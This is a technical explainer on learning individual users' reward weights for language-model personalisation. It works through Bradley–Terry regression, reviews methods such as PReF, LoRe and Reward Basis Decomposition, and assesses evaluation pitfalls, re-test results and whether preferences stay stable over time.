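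A developer can directly ask how much helpfulness a user would trade for humour by showing two replies, one more helpful and the other funnier, and varying the gap until the user has no preference. If the user is indifferent between a reply that is 2 points more helpful and one that is 1 point funnier, then 2w₁ = w₂, and the weights are 1/3 for helpfulness and 2/3 for humour. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people to compare individual features as well as whole options, but notes that people may have no preference about a feature on its own. Someone can prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or colour, and a user can like one funny reply without wanting more humour in general.

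Shenfeld and colleagues compared stated and inferred preferences using PRISM, whose participants had written instructions for their ideal assistant. Replies that followed these instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9 percent of the time. Replies based on inferred weights won 76.7 percent of the time after five choices and 80.2 percent after ten. However, a language model stood in for the participants, both making the choices and judging the replies, so the inferred weights could reflect that model's biases rather than the participants' tastes. The result also does not show how well people would set a slider, because they stated their preferences in words.

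### Fitting weights to choices

Robotics researchers inferred weights this way before language model researchers did. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes earlier work that used people's choices between pairs of driving trajectories to learn how much avoiding collisions mattered relative to keeping speed.

With fixed components, finding a user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression. Let d be the first reply's component scores minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user with weights w chooses the first reply with probability σ(w·d), so d is the input and w holds the coefficients. There is no intercept, and any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum.

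In this example, the components are helpfulness and humour.

| Pair | First reply minus second | User takes | Picked minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | First | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | First | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (0.5, −2) | Second | (−0.5, 2) |

Gradient ascent improves the weights step by step. With a step size of 1, each choice adds 1 − p times its "picked minus rejected" difference to the weights, where p is the probability the current weights give to the user's choice. Choices with a low p therefore count most.

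Starting from (0, 0), every p is 0.5, so the first step gives

0.5 · [(1, −1) + (2, −1) + (−0.5, 2)] = (1.25, 0).

These weights ignore humour. They predict the first two choices but not the third, where they give the rejected reply a lead of 0.625. The values of 1 − p are now 0.22, 0.08 and 0.65, so the third choice dominates the next step:

(1.25, 0) + 0.22 · (1, −1) + 0.08 · (2, −1) + 0.65 · (−0.5, 2) ≈ (1.30, 1.00).

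The picked replies now lead by 0.29, 1.59 and 1.36, so the weights predict all three choices.

Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 56 percent for helpfulness and 44 percent for humour, but any humour weight between 20 and 50 percent also fits the user's choices. The first choice requires helpfulness to count for more than humour, and the third requires humour to count for more than a quarter as much as helpfulness.

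With more steps, the weights would grow without limit while their ratio approached 2 to 1, because they already predict every choice and making them larger only makes the predictions more confident. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, (c/2) · (w₁² + w₂²), from the log-likelihood. With c = 1, the best weights are about (0.67, 0.26), or 72 and 28 percent. The three choices show that this user wants helpfulness more than humour, but the estimate of how much more depends on the fitting method.

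The size of the weights also reflects how consistently the user chooses. Doubling both weights doubles every lead, so larger weights describe someone whose choices are less noisy. The developer loses this information when rescaling the weights for a language model that requires them to sum to one. A negative weight is a bigger problem, because such a model has never been trained on one. If one appears, the developer can refit the weights with a lower limit of zero.

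### Choosing the next question

The system can learn faster by choosing questions that earlier answers have not already covered. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, estimates how uncertain the prediction is for each candidate pair. It first computes the matrix

H = c·I + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

summed over the questions so far, where I is the identity matrix. It then picks the pair with the largest √(dᵀH⁻¹d). A pair gets a low value if earlier questions had similar score differences.

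After the three choices above, with c = 1, a pair with differences of (1, −1) has a value of 0.81 and a pair with (1, 1) has 1.21. PReF would therefore choose the second pair, in which one reply is both more helpful and funnier. This choice makes sense if weights can be negative, because the earlier questions all traded one quality against the other and the user might dislike jokes. If the weights must sum to one, the question is useless, since the better reply leads by exactly 1 for every user. The developer should then count only uncertainty about the balance between components.

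In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen by this rule worked as well as more than 40 random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes a related approach in robotics. It uses patterns in earlier teaching data to find features whose importance is still unclear, then directs people's attention to them. For a language model, if the two responses in each earlier pair were equally funny, the next two should differ in humour.

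### PReF: learning components and weights together

Components chosen in advance may leave out something users care about. PReF instead learns the components and each user's weights together, from users' choices between replies. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies.

1. Enter 1 where the user picked the first reply and 0 where they picked the second.
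2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the table as UΣVᵀ, and keep only the J largest patterns. Use UΣ^½ as starting weights for the users and Σ^½Vᵀ as starting score differences for the pairs.
3. Train a neural network to reproduce those score differences from the text.
4. Adjust the network and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.
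5. For a new user, keep the network fixed and fit only the weights, as in the regression above.

The decomposition finds a few patterns that reproduce most of the table. Suppose Ana and Ben always pick the shorter reply and Cleo always picks the longer one. The decomposition finds two patterns in the 1s and 0s, one for Ana and Ben and one for Cleo. But a single brevity component can describe all three, with positive weights for Ana and Ben and a negative weight for Cleo. Step 4 can reach that solution even if the developer keeps only the first pattern.

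The decomposition matters because step 4 multiplies unknown weights by unknown scores, so the fitting can get stuck in a poor solution. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more between training runs. More components can describe finer differences but need more answers from each user. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, using more than six components brought little improvement.

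PReF needs data in which many people judge the same pairs of replies, and most public datasets lack this overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained mainly on simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise replies and preferring humorous ones. Personalised replies beat the original model's replies 77 percent of the time after five answers from a new simulated user, 83 percent after ten and 85 percent after twenty. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

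They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using the components learned from those 84 simulated users. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, with a focus on science and engineering, although the chart of results covers 25. Each volunteer compared two replies to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used the answers to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 tested a personalised reply against GPT-4o's default reply, and volunteers did not know that the purpose had changed.

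The personalised replies won 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6 percent. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be for the same number of independent comparisons, which fits the large differences between volunteers. Some preferred the personalised reply almost every time, while others had almost no preference.

Part of the gain may not come from personalisation. GPT-4o wrote each personalised reply by revising its default reply, and the system picked the best match from a large pool of revisions. People might prefer a revised reply to the default whoever it was chosen for, so a fairer control would have shown some volunteers revisions chosen for somebody else. The study supports the claim that 10 to 20 questions can be enough to improve replies, but it does not show how accurately the answers recover a person's weights.

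### LoRe: shared components and non-negative weights

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, also learns components that all users share, but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. It starts from an existing reward model that turns a prompt and reply into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). Training learns a matrix A that converts these into a few component scores, so the reward for user i is

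rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · A e(x, y).

The method fits A and all the users' weights together, averaging the loss within each user so that people who made many choices do not dominate. For a new user, A stays fixed and only the weights change. Since the reward model already represents the text, LoRe can learn from people who judged different pairs.

The limits on the weights make them easier to pass to models that take points on the weight simplex. But LoRe needs two components for Ana and Cleo, one that rewards short replies and one that rewards long ones, because it cannot give Cleo a negative weight. It also cannot use larger weights for someone who chooses more consistently.

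Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single reward model for everybody. The table shows how often each predicted a new user's choices correctly.

| Data | Choices from each new user | Single reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM, 643 new users | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

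The PRISM gain is large for so few choices, but later re-tests of LoRe did not reproduce it. The simulated users are also easier to learn than most real people. Each user's weights over ten reward models were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and in the very diverse setting nearly all the weight fell on one model. Even in the setting that Bose and colleagues call near uniform, with α = 0.1, the weights are typically about as concentrated as an equal split between two models. The test therefore mostly shows whether LoRe can identify a user's one or two favourite reward models, rather than how the user balances many qualities.

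These experiments measured predictions and did not generate personalised replies. To generate them, the developer would have to train or guide a language model on the learned components, since a model trained only on helpfulness and humour cannot use weights for other components.

### Reward features: why training needs to know who chose

Barreto and colleagues independently developed almost the same structure and call the learned components reward features, whose weights can be negative. They tested whether training requires a record of who made each choice.

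In one experiment, simulated users each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a reply, such as its length and number of adverbs. The reward model was given the users' choices but not the features. After ten choices from a new user, it predicted about 70 percent of that user's other choices. Thirty choices were enough for it to adapt well, and more brought only small gains.

For comparison, an ordinary reward model was trained without knowing who made each choice, and its last layer was then refitted for each new user. The refitting did not improve the model. When users disagree about a quality, training on their pooled choices can cancel it out, and a later regression cannot recover it. A developer who plans to learn components should therefore store an anonymous user identifier with every choice.

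Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when Barreto and colleagues put ten of a user's choices in the prompt. Both models date from 2024, and the choices were based on the number of adverbs, which few people count when choosing a reply. Prompting a newer model with choices based on tone or detail could work better.

Barreto and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among people. Their bound on the gap between training error and error on new users shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. Collecting more choices from each person without adding people cannot bring it to zero. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest with one choice per person, but a single choice gives no information about which preferences go together in the same person, so training needs at least several choices from many people.

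### A better starting point for new users

Starting the regression from a typical user's weights is usually better than starting from zero, which assumes that nothing is known about a new user. In the earlier example, starting from (1, 0.2) instead of (0, 0) gives (1.33, 0.80) after one step, which already predicts all three choices.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns the starting weights with a method called Meta Reward Modeling, which divides each training user's choices into two sets. The method updates the weights on the smaller set, tests them on the larger one, and then changes the shared starting weights and components so that the same update would work better next time. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this last step.

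The method predicted 64.9 percent of new users' choices on PRISM, compared with 64.2 percent for a single reward model. On Reddit summaries, it predicted 69.0 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for the single model. Using a newer underlying reward model raised the method's accuracy to 65.2 percent on PRISM and 69.6 percent on Reddit summaries. In a separate comparison on PRISM, removing the learned starting point reduced accuracy from 64.9 to 63.1 percent, while removing the extra emphasis on difficult users reduced it only to 64.5 percent.

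The learned starting weights, which all users share, may matter more than the changes made for each user. Cai and colleagues make one update per user with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first update normally changes each weight by about the learning rate, so a user's weights would stay within about 0.001 of the shared start. Such a small change would affect few predictions unless the component scores are very large.

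A developer with named components can use the same idea without this training procedure. They can set the regression's penalty to (c/2) · ‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the weights towards the average user's weights, w₀, instead of towards zero. A new user's weights then start at sensible defaults and move away from them as the user answers more questions.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The example with three choices allowed any humour weight from 20 to 50 percent, but a single estimate does not show that range. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each user as a normal distribution. The mean is an estimate of the user's tastes, and the spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

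A network converts each of the user's choices into a mean and a variance in a shared preference space. The method then combines the choices into one distribution for the user, giving more influence to those with less variance. For example, along one dimension, if one choice has mean 0 and variance 1 and another has mean 3 and variance 0.5, the combined distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.33. Each reward component also has a distribution in this space, and the closer it is to the user's, the more weight the component gets. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

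This measure of uncertainty ignores disagreement between a user's choices. Two choices with the same variances would give a combined variance of 0.33 whether their means were identical or different. The variance shrinks with every choice, so a user who contradicts themselves can look as predictable as one who doesn't.

During training, the method also moves predictions closer to 50 percent when the components disagree about a pair. It divides the weighted lead by √(1 + 0.39s²), where s² is the variance of the component leads, weighted by the user's weights. Suppose one reply leads by 2 on helpfulness but trails by 1 on humour, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted lead is 0.8 and s² is 2.16, so the predicted chance that the user picks this reply falls from 69 to 64 percent. It falls by the same amount even when it is certain that the user wants a 60–40 balance, so the adjustment treats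 wanting a compromise as if it were uncertainty.

In Lee, Kweon and colleagues' tests, the method predicted 61.6 percent of new PRISM users' choices, compared with 60.2 percent for a single reward model. Its predicted probabilities improved more than its accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points, but on the larger of two sets of Reddit summaries it rose from 11.6 to 12.2 points.

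The method computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed their choices, while methods that fit the weights step by step take 83 to 114 milliseconds. A user waiting for a reply wouldn't notice the difference, but it adds up when a developer updates the weights of millions of users.

### Learned components have no names

Learned components fit people's choices, but they do not come with names such as humour. Different components can even give exactly the same rewards. If h is helpfulness and u is humour, then

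0.6h + 0.4u = 0.5(h + u) + 0.1(h − u).

A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the named components is therefore the same as a user with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 on "helpful and funny" and "helpful rather than funny". No number of choices can show which pair of components is right. The penalty in PReF limits the size of the weights but allows many such mixtures, and LoRe's limits on the weights rule out only some of them.

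Shenfeld and colleagues add labels afterwards. They find the main directions in which the component scores vary, give GPT-4 the replies at both ends of each direction, and ask it how they differ. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to traits they had given their simulated users. With real users, there is no list of true traits to check the labels against, and a plausible label may describe only the most extreme replies.

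Without reliable names for the learned components, the developer can't offer users a humour slider or tell them why a reply changed. The probe tests for a faulty scorer are also harder to run, because nobody knows what each component should reward. Barreto and colleagues suggest supplementing the learned components with handcrafted ones for agreed qualities such as safety, helpfulness and factuality. A developer can start with named components, fit the weights by regression, and add learned components only if they clearly improve predictions on choices not used in the fitting. Users can then adjust the weights on the named components directly.

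### Methods without a weighted sum

With a fixed weight, more of a component is always better or always worse, so a weight on length cannot represent a user who likes replies of about 100 words. Ideal-point methods such as PAL represent the user as a point and score replies by how close they are to it, so a reply of 100 words can score higher than one of 30 or 300. Bose and colleagues point out that one version of PAL is nevertheless a weighted sum, with prototype users in place of components.

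Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses a user's past choices into a hidden list of numbers, and a neural network computes a reward from these numbers and the reply. The reward can depend on both in almost any way, but the numbers are not weights that a user could inspect or change. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to write a description of the user from their past choices, then prompts a model to judge replies for that person.

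Cai and colleagues tested all three on new users. The table shows the percentage of choices each predicted correctly.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| Ideal points (PAL) | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Hidden user vector (VPL) | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| Written persona (SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned) | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Weighted sum (Meta Reward Modeling) | 64.9 | 69.0 |

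The standard deviations are around 1 point for most of these methods, so only PAL's shortfall stands out on PRISM. Written personas did about as well as the other methods, and users can read and correct them. They take longer to produce and apply, so Cai and colleagues tested them on only a quarter of each user's choices. A persona also does not provide the numbers that a weight-conditioned model needs, though a developer could show the persona beside the inferred weights to help users spot mistakes.

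## Checking whether a user's weights are real and stable

Fitting weights to a user's choices always produces a set of weights, even if the user picked replies at random. Before using them, the developer should check whether the data determine the weights, whether they predict the user's later choices, and whether they hold for other topics, at later dates, and with a new scorer or language model. Weights can pass one check and fail another. For example, they can predict choices well even when nobody can interpret any single weight.

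### Different weights, same predictions

As the earlier example with helpfulness and humour showed, different learned components can give the same rewards. A user's weights on them are then ambiguous too, which makes it hard to compare users. Suppose a method has learned two components, a and b. Since

w₁a + w₂b = (w₁ − w₂)a + w₂(a + b),

it could just as well have learned the components a and a + b, with weights w₁ − w₂ and w₂. The table shows both versions for two users. The last column is for a pair of replies in which the first leads by 2 on a and trails by 1 on b, so it leads by 1 on a + b.

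| User | Weights on a and b | Weights on a and a + b | Weighted lead in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Eli | (0.3, 0.7) | (−0.4, 0.7) | −0.1 |

Eli seems to like a in one version and dislike it in the other, even though both versions predict the same choices for every possible pair. Grouping users by their weights is also unsafe, because the similarity between users can change with the version. The cosine similarity between Dana's and Eli's weights falls from 0.84 in the first version to 0.55 in the second, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

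Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, prove in general that multiplying the components by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. A developer can therefore trust the difference in total reward between two replies and the predicted probability of a choice, but not any individual weight or learned component. To get interpretable components, Eldagla and colleagues suggest looking for the main ways in which users' total rewards differ, because no such change affects those differences.

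Even the total reward can look unstable if the developer compares two fits as vectors, so the developer should compare their predictions instead. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into halves and fitted a shared reward to each half. As vectors, the two rewards had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. But their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies in predicting one half's choices were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

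Named components with fixed scorers avoid the ambiguity, provided the components vary separately across the pairs. If the more helpful reply is always funnier by the same amount, the choices determine only w₁ + w₂. The problem is less severe when the score differences on two components are strongly but not perfectly correlated. With correlation ρ, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9.

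### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether personal weights predict anything that shared weights miss. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits the weights of user i into two parts:

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ.

All users share w̄, while δᵢ is each user's personal part. As in LoRe, the components are learned from the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each reply, but here the weights can be negative. After fitting everything jointly, the researchers set every δᵢ to zero and measured how much accuracy dropped.

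The data came from two public datasets that record who made each choice. Community Alignment provided 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. PRISM provided 1,029 users but roughly a tenth as much data per user, with a median of 15 pairs in the test set.

On Community Alignment, the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Removing the penalty on large personal parts made no difference, nor did looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs. On PRISM, a user's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen user's. The shared part was useful. The method's accuracy on Community Alignment was about 67 percent, 3 points higher than that of the reward model it started from.

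The researchers then fitted the method on 140 users and learned only the personal part for 60 others. The table shows its accuracy on these new users' remaining choices, averaged over three runs.

| Choices from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal part | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
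| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adding the personal part lowered the average every time. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the personal part fits noise when there are few choices. That is likely, but the drop after 5 choices is within the variation between runs, so the results are better evidence that personal weights did not help than that they did harm.

A method may find no preferences because it can't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues also planted preferences to see whether the method could recover them. They created 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge replies from the same pool. In one test, a single shared reward predicted 52 percent of their choices, while each user's own fitted reward predicted 91 percent. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose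 from 54 to 83 percent with no more data per user than before.

These controls show that the method works when strong preferences exist in the form the method assumes. In both, the researchers defined the preferences as weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers that the method uses. Real tastes may depend on something those numbers leave out, particularly since the numbers come from a model trained to predict what people like in general. The method could also miss subtler tastes, because the weakest signal planted in PRISM was half the size of a typical difference between two replies. Eldagla and colleagues say their result concerns what this method can recover from these data, and does not show that individual preferences are absent. They used only one underlying reward model, and even with artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

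The study also shows that a user's total reward can be stable without reflecting personal taste. When the researchers retrained with different random seeds, each user's total reward stayed almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9998) because it was nearly the same as the shared reward. A developer who wants to know whether a taste is personal should therefore measure the stability of δᵢ rather than wᵢ.

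### The re-tests of LoRe

LoRe's published gain on PRISM was among the largest for learned weights, but Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the method's released preprocessing code. The code stored the chosen reply as plain text and the rejected reply as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected text. The model could therefore identify the rejected reply from the punctuation alone.

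After they corrected this punctuation error, LoRe's accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, no better than its underlying reward model. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the higher published accuracies to this error. The published PRISM figure was 71 percent rather than 98, so it is unclear how much of it came from the error.

On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe was right on 99.5 percent of its training pairs but only 61 percent of the test pairs, 3 percentage points below the original reward model. With a single component, it nearly matched that model, which suggests the extra components were memorising the training choices.

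Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested LoRe separately and found no gain on PRISM either. On Reddit summaries, LoRe beat the single model by 2.0 points when each training annotator supplied 100 choices and by 0.6 points when each supplied 150.

### Positive results on real users

Other methods report small gains on real people's choices. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling and the method of Lee, Kweon and colleagues each gain less than 2 points. These comparisons also change more than the weights. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues replaced their training loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 61.6 to 58.1 percent, below the single model. Much of the gain may therefore come from the loss, which makes predictions less confident when the components disagree, rather than from personalising the weights. Setting each user's weights to the average, as Eldagla and colleagues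 did, would separate the two explanations.

The study of 28 volunteers by Shenfeld and colleagues does not separate them either, because it did not test replies chosen using shared weights.

The written personas of SynthesizeMe gave similar results. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested them on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. Giving a language model information drawn from a user's past choices improved its predictions by up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. But an ordinary reward model trained on everybody's choices did better. With an eight-billion-parameter model on PRISM, it reached 64.3 percent accuracy, while three earlier personalised methods reached 54.2 to 58.2 percent. The ordinary reward model had more training data, which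 may explain part of the difference. Adding personas to it changed its accuracy on PRISM by about a point or less, sometimes for the worse.

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether personas were specific to their users. PRISM participants had described what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched its own user's description or, as a control, a random user's. With the largest model, personas matched their own user's description 56 percent of the time and a random user's 46 to 47 percent of the time. The personas contain some information specific to their users, but most of what makes them plausible would also suit many other people.

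*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of things that the person who asked it wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these requirements and one that avoided them, and a reward model had to score the first higher. The best result in any of three subject areas was 75.94 percent. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle with personal preferences.

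However, Gemini 3 Flash got that score without any information about the user, so a large part of the test must reward general quality rather than fit to individual taste. Ma and colleagues say that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but their annotators rated the rejected answers lower on helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Gemini also wrote both answers, which could give it an advantage as a judge.

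Some personalised methods beat an ordinary reward model trained from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama. On lifestyle questions, variational preference learning reached 67 percent, compared with 58 percent for the ordinary model. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, so it can test whether a scorer uses information about a person to judge one answer, but not whether that person has weights that carry over to the next question.

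### Simulated users who have weights by definition

PersonalLLM, the benchmark that supplied LoRe's simulated users, represents each user as a list of weights over ten reward models. Every simulated user therefore has true weights, which are the same for every prompt and never change. Recovering these weights is a useful test of a method's fitting procedure, as is recovering the planted preferences in Eldagla and colleagues' controls. Success on PersonalLLM cannot show that real people choose according to fixed weights, because the simulated users were built to do so.

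Lee, Kweon and colleagues ran the same methods on PersonalLLM's most diverse users and on PRISM. The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices.

| Method | PersonalLLM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 90.5% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 59.7% |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues' method | 95.1% | 61.6% |

The best method's advantage over a single reward model shrinks from 4.6 points on simulated users to 1.4 on real ones. Even the most diverse simulated users must agree about most pairs, because a single reward model predicts nine in ten of their choices correctly. Their choices also contain little noise, since otherwise no method could predict 95 percent of them.

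Tests in which a language model plays a user with assigned traits have a similar weakness. If the developer tells the model to prefer concise replies, a conciseness component will explain the simulated user's choices. Simulated users are useful for finding bugs and estimating how many questions a method needs, but the developer still needs real people to find out whether personal weights are worth having.

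### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fitting one set of weights per user assumes that the user wants the same balance in every context. Someone may want a humour weight of 0.6 in casual conversation and 0 for medical questions. If half their choices come from each context, a single fit gives a weight of roughly 0.3, which suits neither.

A mixture-of-experts reward model lets the weights vary. A small network, the router, reads the prompt x and sets a weight πₖ(x) for each component:

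r(x, y) = π₁(x)r₁(x, y) + ... + π_K(x)r_K(x, y).

MiCRo, a 2025 method, learns the components and the router from ordinary comparisons and can then adapt the router to a context. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examined what such routers learn from a dataset with academic, professional, cooking and fiction prompts. It measured how evenly a router spreads the weight, from 0 when one component has all of it to 1 when all components have equal weight. MiCRo scored 1.000, and its weights hardly changed with the prompt, although the method allows them to. It still beat a single reward model by about 2 points, but because its weights were nearly constant, that gain probably does not come from adapting to the topic.

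Wang, Mu and colleagues then changed the training so that the router would concentrate on a few components for each prompt. The evenness score fell to 0.157, and the weights followed the topic. The router put 97 percent of the weight on a component that specialised in academic prompts for a question about electrons, and 88 percent on a cooking component for one about garlic. This version was right 70.2 percent of the time, slightly less than the single reward model's 70.7 percent.

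The concentrated weights were more useful for adapting to new preferences. Refitting the router on 50 examples of a preference raised accuracy on the RPR benchmark by 25.8 points when the weights were concentrated, compared with 9.6 points when they were spread evenly. But PReF uses only 10 to 20 answers.

Shared weights may not carry over between settings either. Eldagla and colleagues took the shared reward learned from PRISM, which concentrates on values and controversial subjects, and applied it to Community Alignment. It was right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for the original reward model and 70.5 percent for a reward fitted to Community Alignment. The two datasets also have different participants, so the topics may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy.

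People do not always want a system to apply what it knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, written with and without access to personal memories. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7 percent of the time and the one without 41.9 percent of the time. The rest were ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller.

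To allow for topics without collecting much more data from each person, a developer can write the weights as

wᵢ(x) = w̄ + t(x) + δᵢ,

where t(x) is an adjustment for the topic that all users share. Everyone's choices can then show that humour should count for less in medical questions, and each user's own choices only have to determine δᵢ.

### Repeating choices after a delay

There seems to be no published study that fits the same person's reward weights on two dates. The closest evidence comes from people who repeat earlier choices or look back at earlier statements.

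| Study | What people repeated | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people made 75 choices between replies again | 3 days | 68% picked the same side |
| *DRACULA* | 18 people reselected actions for a research assistant | 5 months | F1 of 0.67 against their earlier selections |
| *PRISM-X* | Participants reread their own description of an ideal assistant | About 2 years | 92% said it still applied |

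These three results measure different things. Choices between replies are noisy even when tastes are constant, so 68 percent agreement does not mean a third of preferences changed in three days. Suppose a person picks the reply they prefer from each pair with probability q. Two independent answers to the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and agreement of 68 percent gives q = 0.8. If every pair is equally difficult, even a perfect model of this person could predict only 80 percent of their choices. If some pairs are easier than others, the limit is between 68 and 80 percent.

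People were more consistent about strong preferences. They picked the same reply again 74 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59 percent of the time when they had called it slightly better. The study then trained a reward model on strong preferences only, using one set of weights for all participants over features such as memory relevance and formatting. The model correctly predicted 72.8 percent of the choices of people who were not in its training data. By the same reasoning as before, 74 percent agreement limits accuracy on strong preferences to about 85 percent or less, so personal weights could add at most about 12 points. Both limits are rough because only ten people took the repeat test.

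*DRACULA* (2026) found that users varied widely in how consistently they repeated their original selections, with F1 scores from 0.43 to 0.95. One participant first wanted a report to start with definitions suited to its audience, but later rejected them as unnecessary for someone who already knew the subject. The choice depended on whether the participant meant to share the report or read it themselves. A system with a single weight on detail would treat this change as noise, although the participant had a clear reason for it. Given each user's history, GPT-5 predicted the original selections about as well as the users' own later selections did.

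The 92 percent agreement in *PRISM-X* (2026) suggests that users' broad wishes are stable, even though daily use of language models among the participants rose from 5 to 32 percent over the same period. But the participants could see their own words when they answered, which makes agreement easy, and a description such as "clear and honest" could still fit a user whose preferred balance between humour and detail had changed completely.

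Individuals also seem to change slowly in logs of real conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that individual users of two chatbot services usually changed much less than the whole user population did. This concerns how people write and what they ask for, not which replies they prefer. The average user can also change because different people join a service, so a developer should update the shared weights even if existing users' tastes are stable.

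Other work gives reasons to expect a user's weights to change somewhat. *HorizonBench* (2026) cites psychological research in which preferences shift with experience, roles and life events, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that most metrics for language models wrongly assume fixed preferences. People can also change their minds about a single reply. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their ratings after acting on a reply, especially those for accuracy and relevance. Choices made straight after reading may therefore give too much weight to qualities that people notice immediately, such as tone, and too little to whether the advice worked.

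### Changing the scorer or the model

A weight's meaning depends on the scorer, so the developer should keep the original pairs and choices as well as the fitted weights. If the scorer changes, they can then rescore the stored replies and refit everyone's weights without asking any more questions. This is essential for learned components, because retraining can return a different but equivalent version of them, as in the example of Dana and Eli.

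Labels for learned components may also depend on which language model is used to define them. Eldagla and colleagues had each of two language models write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as creativity or repetition, and used the average difference between the texts to define a direction for that quality. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, so a component that looked repetitive by one model's definition would look slightly unrepetitive by the other's.

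Written descriptions of a user transfer more easily between models. Ryan and colleagues found that personas written by one model generally helped another predict the same person's choices, even when a small model wrote them for a larger one. A developer could keep a short description of each user as a backup, though such descriptions bring modest gains.

A setting that works well with one language model could put people off with another, even if the scorers stay the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave three models the same instructions for using memories. With Claude Opus 5, people preferred the answer with memories by 48 to 37 percent, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the one without by 60 to 31 percent. After changing the model that writes the replies, the developer should therefore ask a sample of users to compare new replies before reusing old weights.

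### A protocol

The following procedure assumes named components and a record of who made each choice.

1. Hold out whole conversations from each user, so that similar replies do not appear in both the training and the test data.
2. Predict the held-out choices with the user's own weights, the shared weights and the weights of another user picked at random.
3. Calculate intervals for the differences in accuracy by resampling users rather than single choices.
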